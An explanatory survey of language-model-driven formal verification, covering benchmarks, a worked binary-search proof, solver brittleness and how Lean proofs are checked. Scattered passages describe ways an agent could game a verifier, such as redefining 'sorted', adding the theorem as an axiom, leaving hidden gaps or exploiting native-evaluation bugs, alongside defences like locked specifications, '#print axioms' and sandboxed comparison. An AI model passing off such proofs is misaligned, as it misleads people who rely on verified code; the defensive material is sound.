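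AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same approach to larger programs and has produced both kinds of result. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can prove the new method correct for all such matrices by multiplying out its formulas and comparing them with the definition of the product. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google measured this gain in simulations and in its data centres, but no theorem guarantees it.

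AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from June 2023, used reinforcement learning to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its reward favored correct outputs on test inputs and short or fast code. Its routine for three values has 17 instructions instead of 18, and the one for five values has 42 instead of 46. The developers of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, added such routines to its C++ library.

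A small set of tests can prove these routines correct, although a reward based on tests does not generally prove correctness. The instructions only compare and copy values, so the outcome depends only on the order of the inputs. Three values can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and five values in 541. A routine that correctly sorts one example of each order will correctly sort every input of that length.

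AlphaDev saved an instruction in the three-value routine. At one point, the usual version calculates the smallest of A, B and C. The preceding code has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version calculates only the smaller of A and B. This shorter step would be wrong without that guarantee.

### Language models that write programs and proofs

A language model can write a program and its proof in one attempt, and the verifier's error messages can guide the next attempt. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call the task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a language model writes code from an informal description. Their procedure is simple:

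1. The language model receives the specification and a file with gaps for the program and the proof.
2. A script puts the model's text into the gaps and checks it for known ways around the verifier, such as unproved assumptions.
3. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

Each language model had five attempts per task, or ten for a set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. It could change the program between attempts if another version seemed easier to prove correct.

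The benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications. The reported success rates are 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, on between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks per language. A task counts as solved if any of nine language models solved it. The best single model was GPT-5 in Lean and Verus, where it solved 17.9% and 30.9% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny, where it solved 67.5%.

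The three languages had partly different tasks, so the rates reflect differences between the tasks as well as the tools. Zhao and colleagues used matched tasks, which allow a fairer comparison, and most models did best in Dafny there too. In the vericoding benchmark, longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification had little relation to success. A short specification can require a long program or a difficult proof. Some specifications were also too weak, so a successful program did not always match its description.

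These rates are now out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks, with a search tool for Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 model calls per task. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them. The additional calls and the search tool account for part of the increase, since performance rose with the number of calls.

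Yao also compared a single agent that keeps working on one attempt with a system that divides the work among several agents and decides which should continue. The multi-agent system solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks and used less text. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where long uninterrupted work mattered most.

### Where the attempts fail

To find out which part of the work is hardest, one has to test the parts separately. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, did this with problems from the programming websites LeetCode and Codeforces. They first published the benchmark in May 2026, and the results below come from a later version with 1,006 problems. Each problem has a description in English, a specification for Verus that experts reviewed, a program in Rust and a proof. Ten language models had one attempt at each task, and GPT-5.5 had the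 best overall results:

| Given | To be written | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| description | program | 97.51% |
| specification | program | 77.44% |
| description and specification | program | 84.49% |
| description | specification | 57.16% |
| specification and program | proof | 13.82% |
| description | all three | 6.76% |

The programs in the first three rows only had to pass tests. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer correct programs when it received the specification as well as the description. This was often because language models copied unbounded integers from the Verus specification into the program. Verus doesn't allow them there, since they exist only for the proof.

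Proofs were by far the hardest part. GPT-5.5 achieved 6.76% when it had to write the specification, the program and the proof. This is close to the 7.7% obtained by multiplying the success rates for the three parts, so a low rate on any one of them limits the overall rate.

A single attempt leaves out the feedback that makes automated search effective. On 200 of the problems, Xie and colleagues compared ten independent attempts at the proof with up to ten rounds of repair, in which the model saw its previous proof and the error messages. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with independent attempts and 48.5% with repair. Feedback did not help GLM-4.7-Flash, a much weaker model, which proved 3.5% with independent attempts and 2.5% with repair.

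Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference. Over 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving. For such models, starting again several times worked at least as well as repair with the same computing power.

The content of the error message matters as well. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the detailed messages from Rocq or Lean with a bare "accepted" or "rejected". On Verina, a collection of 189 Lean tasks, the number of solved tasks fell from 176 to 110. A detailed message lists what is still to be proved and which facts are available, so the model can work on the unproved part without changing the rest.

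By October 2026, newer models had exceeded VeriContest's proof score. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to translate Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. They applied it to all 1,007 problems in an earlier version of VeriContest, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with up to 40 official checks per theorem and unlimited informal ones. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

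The change of verifier does not explain most of this improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The model may have seen the Verus proofs, which had been public since May, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. In both experiments the model received a finished program and a specification, so the results update the proof score but not the scores for writing specifications or doing the whole task.

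A reliable checker also makes it possible to save money by trying a weaker model first. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the whole run with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the theorems that Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although the median proof took much longer.

A system can settle every task in existing collections and still leave many new statements unproved. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that their system settled all 77 of Zhao and colleagues' tasks and all 189 in Verina by proving or refuting the given statement. They then had a language model write new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with 30 minutes for each. Nobody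 had proved these statements beforehand, so some of the rest may be false.

### Planning the program and the proof together

The choice of program can make the proof much easier or harder. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, illustrate this with a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and no element to be larger. Here are two ways to write it:

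```
A:  the maximum of [x] is x
    the maximum of a longer list is the larger of
    its first element and the maximum of the rest

B:  m := first element
    for each later element y:  m := larger of m and y
    return m
```

Version A is easy to prove correct by induction. We assume that the function correctly returns m, the maximum of the rest of the list, and show that it then works for the whole list. The larger of m and the first element is in the list, and no element exceeds it.

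The same argument fails for version B. On the list [7,5,2], induction gives a fact about the rest, [5,2]. But after its first step, the program holds 7 and has only [2] left to examine, so that fact doesn't apply. The proof needs a more general statement: for any starting value and any list, the loop returns the largest number among them. Nothing in the specification suggests this statement, which is needed only because of how version B works.

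An agent that writes version B first may discover the problem only after several failed proofs. It then has to find the general statement or throw away the program. P³, the method that Li and colleagues published in August 2026, makes the agent plan the program and the proof before it writes either. Each plan describes the program's structure, the main steps of the proof and the auxiliary facts the proof will need. The agent compares several plans and chooses one whose program seems easy to prove correct and still uses a suitable algorithm. If a small part of the proof fails later, the agent repairs that part, but if the proof needs a fact or an algorithm that the plan doesn't contain, the agent makes a new plan.

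Li and colleagues tested the method with four language models on Verina, on Zhao and colleagues' tasks, and on 108 new tasks based on open-source libraries. Every solution also had to follow an instruction about the algorithm or its speed, because agents had sometimes met the specifications with impractically slow programs. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.7:

| Method | Verina | Zhao and colleagues' tasks | Library tasks |
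|---|---|---|---|
| No prescribed method | 68.8% | 39.0% | 13.9% |
| Program first, then proof | 68.3% | 40.3% | 17.6% |
| Plan for the program only | 69.8% | 44.8% | 13.9% |
| Plan for program and proof | 74.6% | 48.1% | 22.2% |

Joint planning had the highest success rate for every model on every set of tasks, beating the better of the first two methods by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The third row helps explain why, since planning only the program helped less on the first two sets and did worse on the library tasks than writing the program without a plan. The library tasks involve several functions that must work together, and functions that are reasonable individually can be hard to connect in a proof.

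Each method had only one run per task, and some of the differences are small. On the library tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's advantage of 4.6 points amounts to five more solved tasks, which could be partly luck. The consistent advantage across all 12 combinations of model and task set is stronger evidence than any single difference.

Letting an agent write the program itself does not always help. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects, with 90 minutes for each. In one setting the agents wrote both the programs and the proofs, and in the other they received finished programs. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27 projects in the first setting and 25 in the second. Across all four agent configurations, however, 13 attempts succeeded only when the agent wrote the programs, and 17 succeeded only when it received them.

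In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler but somewhat slower one, and then proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 for the supplied programs. More often, the agents settled on a program early and spent the rest of their time on the proof. Even when they got stuck, they didn't look for a program that would be easier to verify.

### Verified key-value stores

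Agarwal and colleagues built a system that revises the program. They applied it to distributed key-value stores, databases that keep copies of data on several machines and look up each value by a key. Messages between the machines can arrive in many orders, and tests can cover only a small share of those orders.

The specifications describe what clients may observe. "Read your writes", for example, requires that a client who stores a value and then reads it never gets an older one. "Causal consistency" requires that if one write may have influenced another, nobody sees the later one without the earlier one. In a discussion forum, this prevents a reply from appearing before the question it answers.

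The Inductive Deductive Synthesis method develops the program and its proof in small steps. An agent writes part of the program and the matching part of the proof in Rocq, and marks the unfinished parts with placeholders. Rocq then checks whether the finished parts fit together. If Rocq rejects them, the agent can fix the problem before building on it. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because a placeholder may stand for a false statement. The system therefore monitors whether the number of unfinished parts goes down. If progress stops, another agent reviews the failed attempts and suggests either an auxiliary fact or a new design.

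One of the specifications came from Chapar, an earlier project in which experts needed 9 to 12 months for the proof. The system first stored all the data of each machine as one large object, so every step of the proof had to deal with all keys and messages at once, and the proof got stuck. The system then changed the design to give each key its own small table, which divided the proof into one manageable case per key. It finished after 10 hours, at a cost of $148.

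In results published in May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues compared their system with two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6. All three had the same budget and three runs for each of seven specifications. A specification counted as solved if at least two runs succeeded. The new system solved all seven, and the other agents solved two each. The new system averaged 6.8 hours and $106 per specification. It used Codex as its main language model, so its advantage over Codex comes mostly from how it organises the search.

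Further experiments support this explanation. When the system had to finish the program before starting the proof, it solved only one of the seven specifications in a majority of runs. Without detailed error messages from Rocq, it solved none of them in more than one run out of three.

The system also measured the speed of its candidates and used the results to guide the search. This didn't weaken the proof, because a fast candidate still had to meet the specification. The finished stores were up to three times as fast as Chapar's published version. As in superoptimisation, the search could try unusual designs that experts might avoid because each one needs a new proof.

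People wrote all seven specifications, which took considerable expertise. The specifications omit some functions a company would need from such a database, including recovering from faults and adding or removing machines while it runs, so the proofs don't cover those functions.

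## Proving that the program meets the specification

Binary search looks for a value, called the key, in a sorted array. It compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats this with the other half. The method is simple, but programmers often get the details wrong. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, quotes the textbook author Jon Bentley as saying that the first binary search appeared in 1946, but the first that worked for arrays of every length appeared only in 1962. A quiz in *Communications of the ACM* presents several faulty versions before one that works.

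### The program and its loop invariant

In the version below, n is the number of elements in the array a, positions run from 0 to n − 1, and the division rounds down.

```
precondition:   a[i] ≤ a[j] for all positions i < j
program:        lo := 0; hi := n
                while lo < hi do
                    mid := (lo + hi) / 2
                    if a[mid] < key then lo := mid + 1
                    else if a[mid] > key then hi := mid
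                    else return mid
                return −1
postcondition:  either the result r is a position and a[r] = key,
                or r = −1 and key is not in a
```

The specification also has to forbid changes to the array. Otherwise, a program could write the key into position 0 and return 0.

The part still to be searched starts at position lo and ends just before position hi. The proof rests on this loop invariant:

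```
1.  0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n
2.  every element to the left of lo is smaller than key
3.  every element from position hi onwards is larger than key
```

Here is a search for 6 in the array [2,3,5,7,11,13,17], with one row for the start and one for the end of each pass:

| lo | hi | Known to be smaller | Still to search | Known to be larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | none | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 | none |
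| 0 | 3 | none | 2, 3, 5 | 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 5 | 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 5 | none | 7, 11, 13, 17 |

### The proof

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot go through its passes one by one. With an invariant, proving four statements is enough.

The invariant holds at the start. With lo = 0 and hi = n, part 1 becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n ≤ n. Parts 2 and 3 hold because there are no elements before position 0 or from position n onwards.

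Each pass through the loop keeps the invariant. Suppose it holds and lo < hi. The average of lo and hi, rounded down, is then at least lo and less than hi, so mid is a valid position. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, because the array is sorted. The program can therefore set lo to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger than the key, so is everything to its right, and the program can set hi to mid. If the two are equal, the program returns mid, which meets the postcondition. Showing that each pass keeps the invariant is the only step of the proof that uses the precondition. In the unsorted array [3,1,2], a search for 3 would check the 1 in the middle and wrongly discard the 3 to its left.

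The invariant implies the postcondition when the loop exits. The loop ends when lo < hi is false, and part 1 gives lo ≤ hi, so lo = hi. Every element is then either before index lo, and so smaller than the key, or at index hi or later, and so larger. The key is therefore not in the array, and −1 is the right result.

Each pass that doesn't return either raises lo or lowers hi, so hi − lo shrinks. Because hi − lo is an integer that cannot fall below zero, the loop must end within n passes. Each pass at least halves the range, so the true limit is much lower, at most 30 passes for a billion elements.

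### Asking a solver for a violation

An automated verifier derives these statements, called *verification conditions*, from the annotated program and has an SMT solver look for a violation of each. In the branch that sets lo to mid + 1, a violation of part 2 would have to satisfy all of these lines:

```
a[i] ≤ a[j] for all positions i < j       precondition
0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n                           invariant, part 1
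a[i] < key for every i from 0 to lo − 1   invariant, part 2
lo < hi                                   loop condition
mid = (lo + hi) / 2                       assignment
a[mid] < key                              branch condition
0 ≤ k < mid + 1 and a[k] ≥ key            violation at position k
```

The solver checks two cases for k. If k = mid, then a[k] and a[mid] are the same element, which cannot be both less than the key and greater than or equal to it. If k < mid, the precondition gives a[k] ≤ a[mid], so a[k] is less than the key, which again contradicts the last line. No values satisfy all seven lines, so the verification condition holds.

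The precondition covers every pair of positions, so the solver has to find the pair that the proof needs. Verifiers help by attaching patterns to such statements. A pattern might tell the solver to apply the precondition to i and j whenever a[i] and a[j] both occur in the problem. Here a[k] and a[mid] occur, so the solver would apply it to k and mid, which is the pair it needs. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar query from Verus, for a loop that finds an upper bound of a list. The paper's simplified version of the query fits on half a page, but the original has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard types.

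A program can have more than one suitable invariant. The Dafny guide proves nearly the same binary search with a weaker one, which requires only that elements outside the range differ from the key. This is enough to show that the key is absent once the range is empty, and because the array is sorted, each pass discards only elements that differ from the key.

### The same proof in a proof assistant

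In a proof assistant such as Lean, one could start from a recursive version of the program, which calls itself instead of looping:

```
search(lo, hi) =
    if lo ≥ hi then −1
    else let mid = (lo + hi) / 2 in
        if a[mid] < key then search(mid + 1, hi)
        else if a[mid] > key then search(lo, mid)
        else mid
```

To reason about this function, Lean needs a proof that it always finishes, which it does because hi − lo shrinks with each recursive call. The theorem is then that if a is sorted and lo and hi satisfy the invariant, search(lo, hi) meets the postcondition. The proof is by induction on hi − lo, so it can assume the theorem for every smaller range.

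The user gives Lean a series of commands, called tactics. One starts the induction, and another splits the proof into cases for the three possible results of the comparison. After each command, Lean displays what is left to prove and which facts are available. In the first case, the theorem for the smaller range covers search(mid + 1, hi), provided that mid + 1 and hi satisfy the invariant. The user therefore has to prove a[k] < key for every k up to mid, and can again treat k < mid and k = mid separately. Setting lo to 0 and hi to n then gives the theorem for the whole array.

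The two families of tools are becoming more alike. Lean now has mvcgen, a tool that generates verification conditions, and grind, a tactic whose design was inspired by SMT solvers, according to Lean's creator, de Moura.

### When the numbers have a limit

The proof treats lo, hi and their sum as mathematical integers, which have no largest value. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. Suppose lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 1,500,000,010. Their sum should be 3,000,000,010, but in Java it wraps around to −1,294,967,286, and half of this is −647,483,643. The program then tries to read an array element at a negative position and stops with an error.

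The binary search in Java's standard library had a bug that went unreported for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. Bentley had proved a binary search correct and tested it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch, who had attended Bentley's lectures, used the same formula for the midpoint when he later wrote the Java version. The bug appears only with arrays of more than about a billion elements, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

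The solution is to calculate the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo) / 2. In the example, this gives 1,500,000,000 + 5. The difference hi − lo lies between 0 and n, and the result lies between lo and hi, so nothing goes out of range. The rest of the proof stays the same because it uses only lo ≤ mid < hi. Bloch also suggested a fix for C, but had to correct it in 2008 because the C standard doesn't define what happens when the sum of two signed integers is too large.

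Whether a verifier finds this bug depends on its settings and on the program's types. Dafny's ordinary integers have no limit, but a programmer can declare a type with a limited range, and Dafny then requires a proof that every result stays within it. Gobra, a verifier for Go, checks for overflow only if the user asks. Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* turns on this check for a binary search that Gobra had accepted without it. Gobra then reports that the midpoint may overflow, and it accepts the program once the formula is repaired. For an array of 2^31 elements, the repaired program passes with 64-bit integers but not with 32-bit ones, which can't hold the array's length.

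Bloch concludes that a proof is not enough and that programmers must also test. Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch this bug, though, because they would have needed an enormous array. An SMT solver can find it from the formula alone. In *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, Erkok gives a solver the midpoint calculation with 32-bit integers, and it finds that the values 2,147,475,456 and 2,147,483,646 produce a midpoint of −4,097.

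### Why a proof fails

An error message from a verifier can have four quite different causes:

| Cause | Typical sign | Example in binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program | a real run breaks the postcondition, crashes or never ends | `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1` |
| Wrong specification | a real run breaks the postcondition, but its result is what people want | the postcondition demands the key's first position when any would do |
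| Weak invariant | the counterexample starts from a state that no run reaches | the invariant contains only part 1 |
| Solver without a result | there is no counterexample, and small changes to the query alter the outcome | the midpoint uses a bit shift while the invariant uses ordinary integers |

A timeout that looks like a weakness of the solver can be caused by an error in the program. With `lo := mid`, the program gets stuck when lo is 4 and hi is 5, because mid is then 4 and lo never changes. The invariant still holds, so only the proof of termination fails. Escher Technologies' *verifying a binary search part 2* (2010) shows a loop with a similar error, for which the company's verifier reported only that it had run out of time while trying to prove that the range shrinks.

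A counterexample does not determine whether to change the program or the specification. When searching for 1 in [1,1,1], the program above returns position 1. This is a bug if callers need the first occurrence, which Go's library function guarantees, but is otherwise fine.

If the postcondition is too weak, the program's own proof succeeds but proofs about the code that calls it can fail, because verifiers such as Dafny and Gobra use only a function's specification at each call. The first specification in Viper Project's *Binary Search* allows the search to return any occurrence of the value. The program passes, but when a caller searches for 1 in [0,1,1,2,3,5,8], Gobra cannot prove that the result is position 1, since position 2 is also allowed. Gobra also fails to prove that the search finds a 1 at all, even though this follows from the specification, probably because the solver missed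 the relevant case. Adding an intermediate assertion to the code often helps the solver find such a proof.

The most confusing failures involve correct programs with correct specifications. A 2025 post on the Dafny blog gives a program for the whole-number square root r of N:

```
r := 0
while (r + 1) × (r + 1) ≤ N do r := r + 1
postcondition:  r × r ≤ N < (r + 1) × (r + 1)
```

Dafny rejects the program without a loop invariant. When the loop exits, its condition is false, which proves the second half of the postcondition, N < (r + 1) × (r + 1). But the verifier can't prove the first half, r × r ≤ N. For N = 10, it can't rule out r = 100, although the real program stops at r = 3. Adding the invariant r × r ≤ N excludes such values, and the proof succeeds.

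An invariant can be true in every run and still be too weak to prove on its own. For example, a loop might add i to a total s and then raise i by 1, with both starting at 0. The total never becomes negative, but the invariant "s ≥ 0" allows s = 0 and i = −1, and one pass from there makes s negative. The invariant also needs i ≥ 0.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, look for such problems before they attempt a proof. Their tool runs a version of the program on random inputs and checks whether each part of the invariant is true. It then alters states from these runs. If an altered state satisfies the invariant but the state after the next pass doesn't, the invariant is too weak. The tool also repeats the test with each part removed in turn to see which parts are needed. This testing doesn't prove anything, but it can save days of work on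 a hopeless proof. In seven cases, Wesselink and colleagues tried every available way of helping the solver before they checked the statement itself and found that it was false.

When a statement passes such tests and the solver still gets no result, the type of reasoning may be the problem. Dafny's documentation lists three common sources of trouble: multiplying or dividing variables, statements about all values of some kind, and facts that connect ordinary integers with bit operations. It recommends checking each statement in a separate query to find the one that takes too long, then proving that statement in smaller steps.

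### Proofs that stop working

A proof can also fail after it has succeeded, even if nobody has changed the program. An SMT solver makes many arbitrary choices as it searches, and some depend on the names in a file or the order of the definitions. Renaming a variable or updating the solver can make the search much longer. Verification engineers call such proofs *brittle*.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability by shuffling the statements within queries without changing their meaning. They called a query unstable if the solver finished in time for some orders but not others, or if the running times varied by at least as much as their average. For Z3, the solver that Dafny uses, 8% of randomly chosen queries from one kind of model checking were unstable, as were 29% of the difficult ones. For queries from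 another kind of tool, the shares were 0% and 1%. Some queries took almost 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in the best one. None of the queries came from Dafny or Verus, so the percentages may not apply to those tools. However, a verified program can depend on thousands of queries, and verification fails if even one of them fails.

Giving the solver too many facts makes a proof more brittle, because the solver can spend its time on irrelevant ones. Wesselink and colleagues therefore hide the definitions in a program's specification and invariants from the solver, and reveal each one only in the small auxiliary proofs that need it. For one graph algorithm, a version that hid only some of the definitions had 36 timeouts. Hiding all of them removed every timeout and cut the solver's work by 93%. Splitting a large query into one query per statement often helps too, but for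 another algorithm it made the verifier run out of memory. Dafny can also repeat a proof with different random choices. If the solver's work varies widely between runs, the proof is likely to break later, and repairing it in advance takes less work.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a typical case. Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops the SPARK verifier, had proved some memory operations correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the current prover no longer accepted the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. An AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour, most of it spent waiting for the prover, and later reduced the time limit the proof needed from 600 seconds to 120.

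A proof sometimes stops working because it should never have succeeded, not because it is brittle. In a message on the mailing list of Frama-C, a verifier for C, a user welcomed the news that a binary search no longer passed after a solver update (Frama-C, 2010). The program calculated its midpoint as (high + low) / 2, and the earlier success had been a mistake.

### Proof writing with language-model agents

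In early 2025, language models mostly supplied single pieces of a proof. The tool described on the Dafny blog prompts a language model for five possible annotations, such as invariants, and tries each at every suitable place in the program. It keeps the first one that Dafny can prove, then prompts for more. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) makes the feedback more specific. If an invariant holds at the start of the loop and each pass preserves it, but it does not imply the postcondition, the method prompts the model to work only on that last step.

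Agents can do more of the work. The system in *ProofCoder* (2026) can return to earlier states of a proof and choose what to examine next. In 2025, a researcher at the software company Galois used Anthropic's Claude Code to formalise in Lean an old research paper on concurrent programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many difficult steps, but that the work was probably slower than doing it by hand. The rarest mistakes caused the most delay. The agent sometimes misunderstood a concept and wrote a wrong definition, which produced no error message. It then recorded the misunderstanding in comments and relied on them later.

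Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, report that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reported that its agent had proved, without human help, all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. People had already proved these theorems, so the agent started from statements known to be true and arranged in a workable order.

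Wesselink and colleagues started from algorithms as published in research papers. Using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, they verified 37 of them in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny code and proof. One of these algorithms tests whether a network stays connected after any two nodes are removed. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm, and theirs took 14 days. Other proofs took between one day and four months, including long breaks while a proof was stuck.

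People mainly reviewed the specifications and suggested a new direction when the agent made no progress. Once they had approved a specification, software locked it and every definition it used. The definitions had to be locked too because an agent could otherwise redefine "sorted" as a condition that no array meets. The precondition of binary search would then look the same, but the proof would be vacuous.

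## Checking the proof and the proof checker

When an agent proves binary search correct in Lean, it delivers a file, often a very long one, that Lean accepts without errors. People who want to use the program still need to know whether the file proves the specification they agreed on and whether Lean accepted it correctly. They can investigate both without reading the proof.

### What the kernel does

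One step in the proof for binary search shows that an element a[k] to the left of the middle is smaller than the key. In Lean, a person or a language model would ask for this step with a tactic. The tactic looks through the known facts and Lean's library and puts together a small piece of proof:

```
known facts:  h1 proves a[k] ≤ a[mid]
              h2 proves a[mid] < key
theorem:      lt_of_le_of_lt: if x ≤ y and y < z, then x < z
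proof:        lt_of_le_of_lt h1 h2
```

The kernel checks the proof without repeating the search. It replaces x, y and z with a[k], a[mid] and key, then checks that h1 and h2 prove the theorem's two conditions and that the theorem's conclusion is the required statement. If a faulty tactic had supplied a proof of a[mid] ≤ key as h2, the kernel would have rejected the step, because the theorem requires a strict inequality. The kernel has checked the library theorem in the same way, down to the axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof.

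Tactics and language models don't have to be reliable, because the kernel re-checks every step. The slides *ATP Tech Roadmap* trace this design to work by Milner in 1979, in which a small kernel implements the logic and only the kernel can create theorems. Lean also stores each finished proof, so a different program can check it again.

The kernel has to be *sound*, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A single failure makes every theorem doubtful, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by x − y gives 0 = x − y, so any two numbers x and y are equal. Then 5 = 7, and a program that returns 5 where the specification requires 7 can be proved correct.

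### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For a Lean proof about binary search, this includes the specification, the axioms, the kernel, the software and hardware that run the kernel, and the assumption that the mathematical description of the program matches the code that people run.

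Some parts of the trusted base are easy to overlook, such as GMP, a library Lean can use to calculate with very large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), bugs in older versions of GMP can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, so Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer.

The trusted base of an automated verifier such as Dafny is larger because it includes the software that finds the proof. If the SMT solver reports that no violation exists, Dafny normally accepts the answer without having a kernel check the reasoning. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and a bug in the solver, or in the translation of the program into formulas, can lead Dafny to accept an incorrect program.

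A solver's two possible answers are not equally easy to check. If it reports a violation, anyone can put the values into the formulas and see whether they fit. If it reports that no violation exists, the answer covers every possible combination of values and needs a proof. Some solvers can supply one as a *certificate*, which a much smaller program can check. For example, a solver might report that no numbers satisfy both of these conditions:

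```
x − y ≤ −1
y − x ≤ 0
```

The certificate could be the instruction to add the two lines. This gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the conditions contradict each other. A real query may contain thousands of lines, and finding the right ones to add can take a long search, but checking the sum is easy. Certificates can remove the need to trust the solver, but the translation from program to formulas must still be trusted.

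### Checks on a delivered proof

When Lean accepts a theorem, two blue check marks appear next to it in the editor. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes these as sufficient for everyday work, where everybody is trying to write a valid proof. It recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. This is sensible even if the language model has no intent to deceive, because an automated search keeps whatever the checker accepts, and that could be an invalid proof that happens to exploit a bug.

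The simplest extra check is for placeholders. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof lets a Lean user leave a gap and continue with other work. Lean gives a warning for a gap in the theorem itself, but the blue check marks appear even if the theorem depends on another one with a gap. The command `#print axioms` finds these hidden gaps by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For an ordinary finished proof, the list should contain nothing except these three:

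- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal;
- `Quot.sound`: when a user groups objects by some equivalence, equivalent objects become equal;
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from anything that is not empty.

A gap in the proof appears on the list as `sorryAx`, which Lean's documentation warns can prove anything. Any other name on the list needs an explanation. For example, an agent could declare "this binary search is correct" as a new axiom and prove the theorem from it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the theorem follows from the axiom.

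*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a joke published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why the list matters. It presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem whose real Lean proof has 13 million lines, and Lean displayed the blue check marks. The false proof relied on *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code to do a calculation and adds the result as an axiom. This can be much faster than calculating in the kernel, but it puts the compiler in the trusted base. Here, the compiled version of a text function could give a different result from the function's logical definition, which led to a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom. About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the problem, and another developer removed the remaining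 mismatch five days later. External checkers have no access to Lean's compiler, so they can't check proofs that use native evaluation.

Lean files can also contain code that runs while Lean processes them. Mathematicians use this feature to add notation and tactics, but such code could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by passing the stored theorems through the kernel again.

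Code in the file can even change the meaning of the notation, so that a theorem looks right on the screen but states something else. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the agreed theorem with a gap instead of a proof, and the agent supplies a "solution" file. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the main steps:

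1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should keep the agent's code from affecting anything outside it.
2. It exports both files in a data format that contains the definitions, theorems and proofs.
3. It checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through the kernel.

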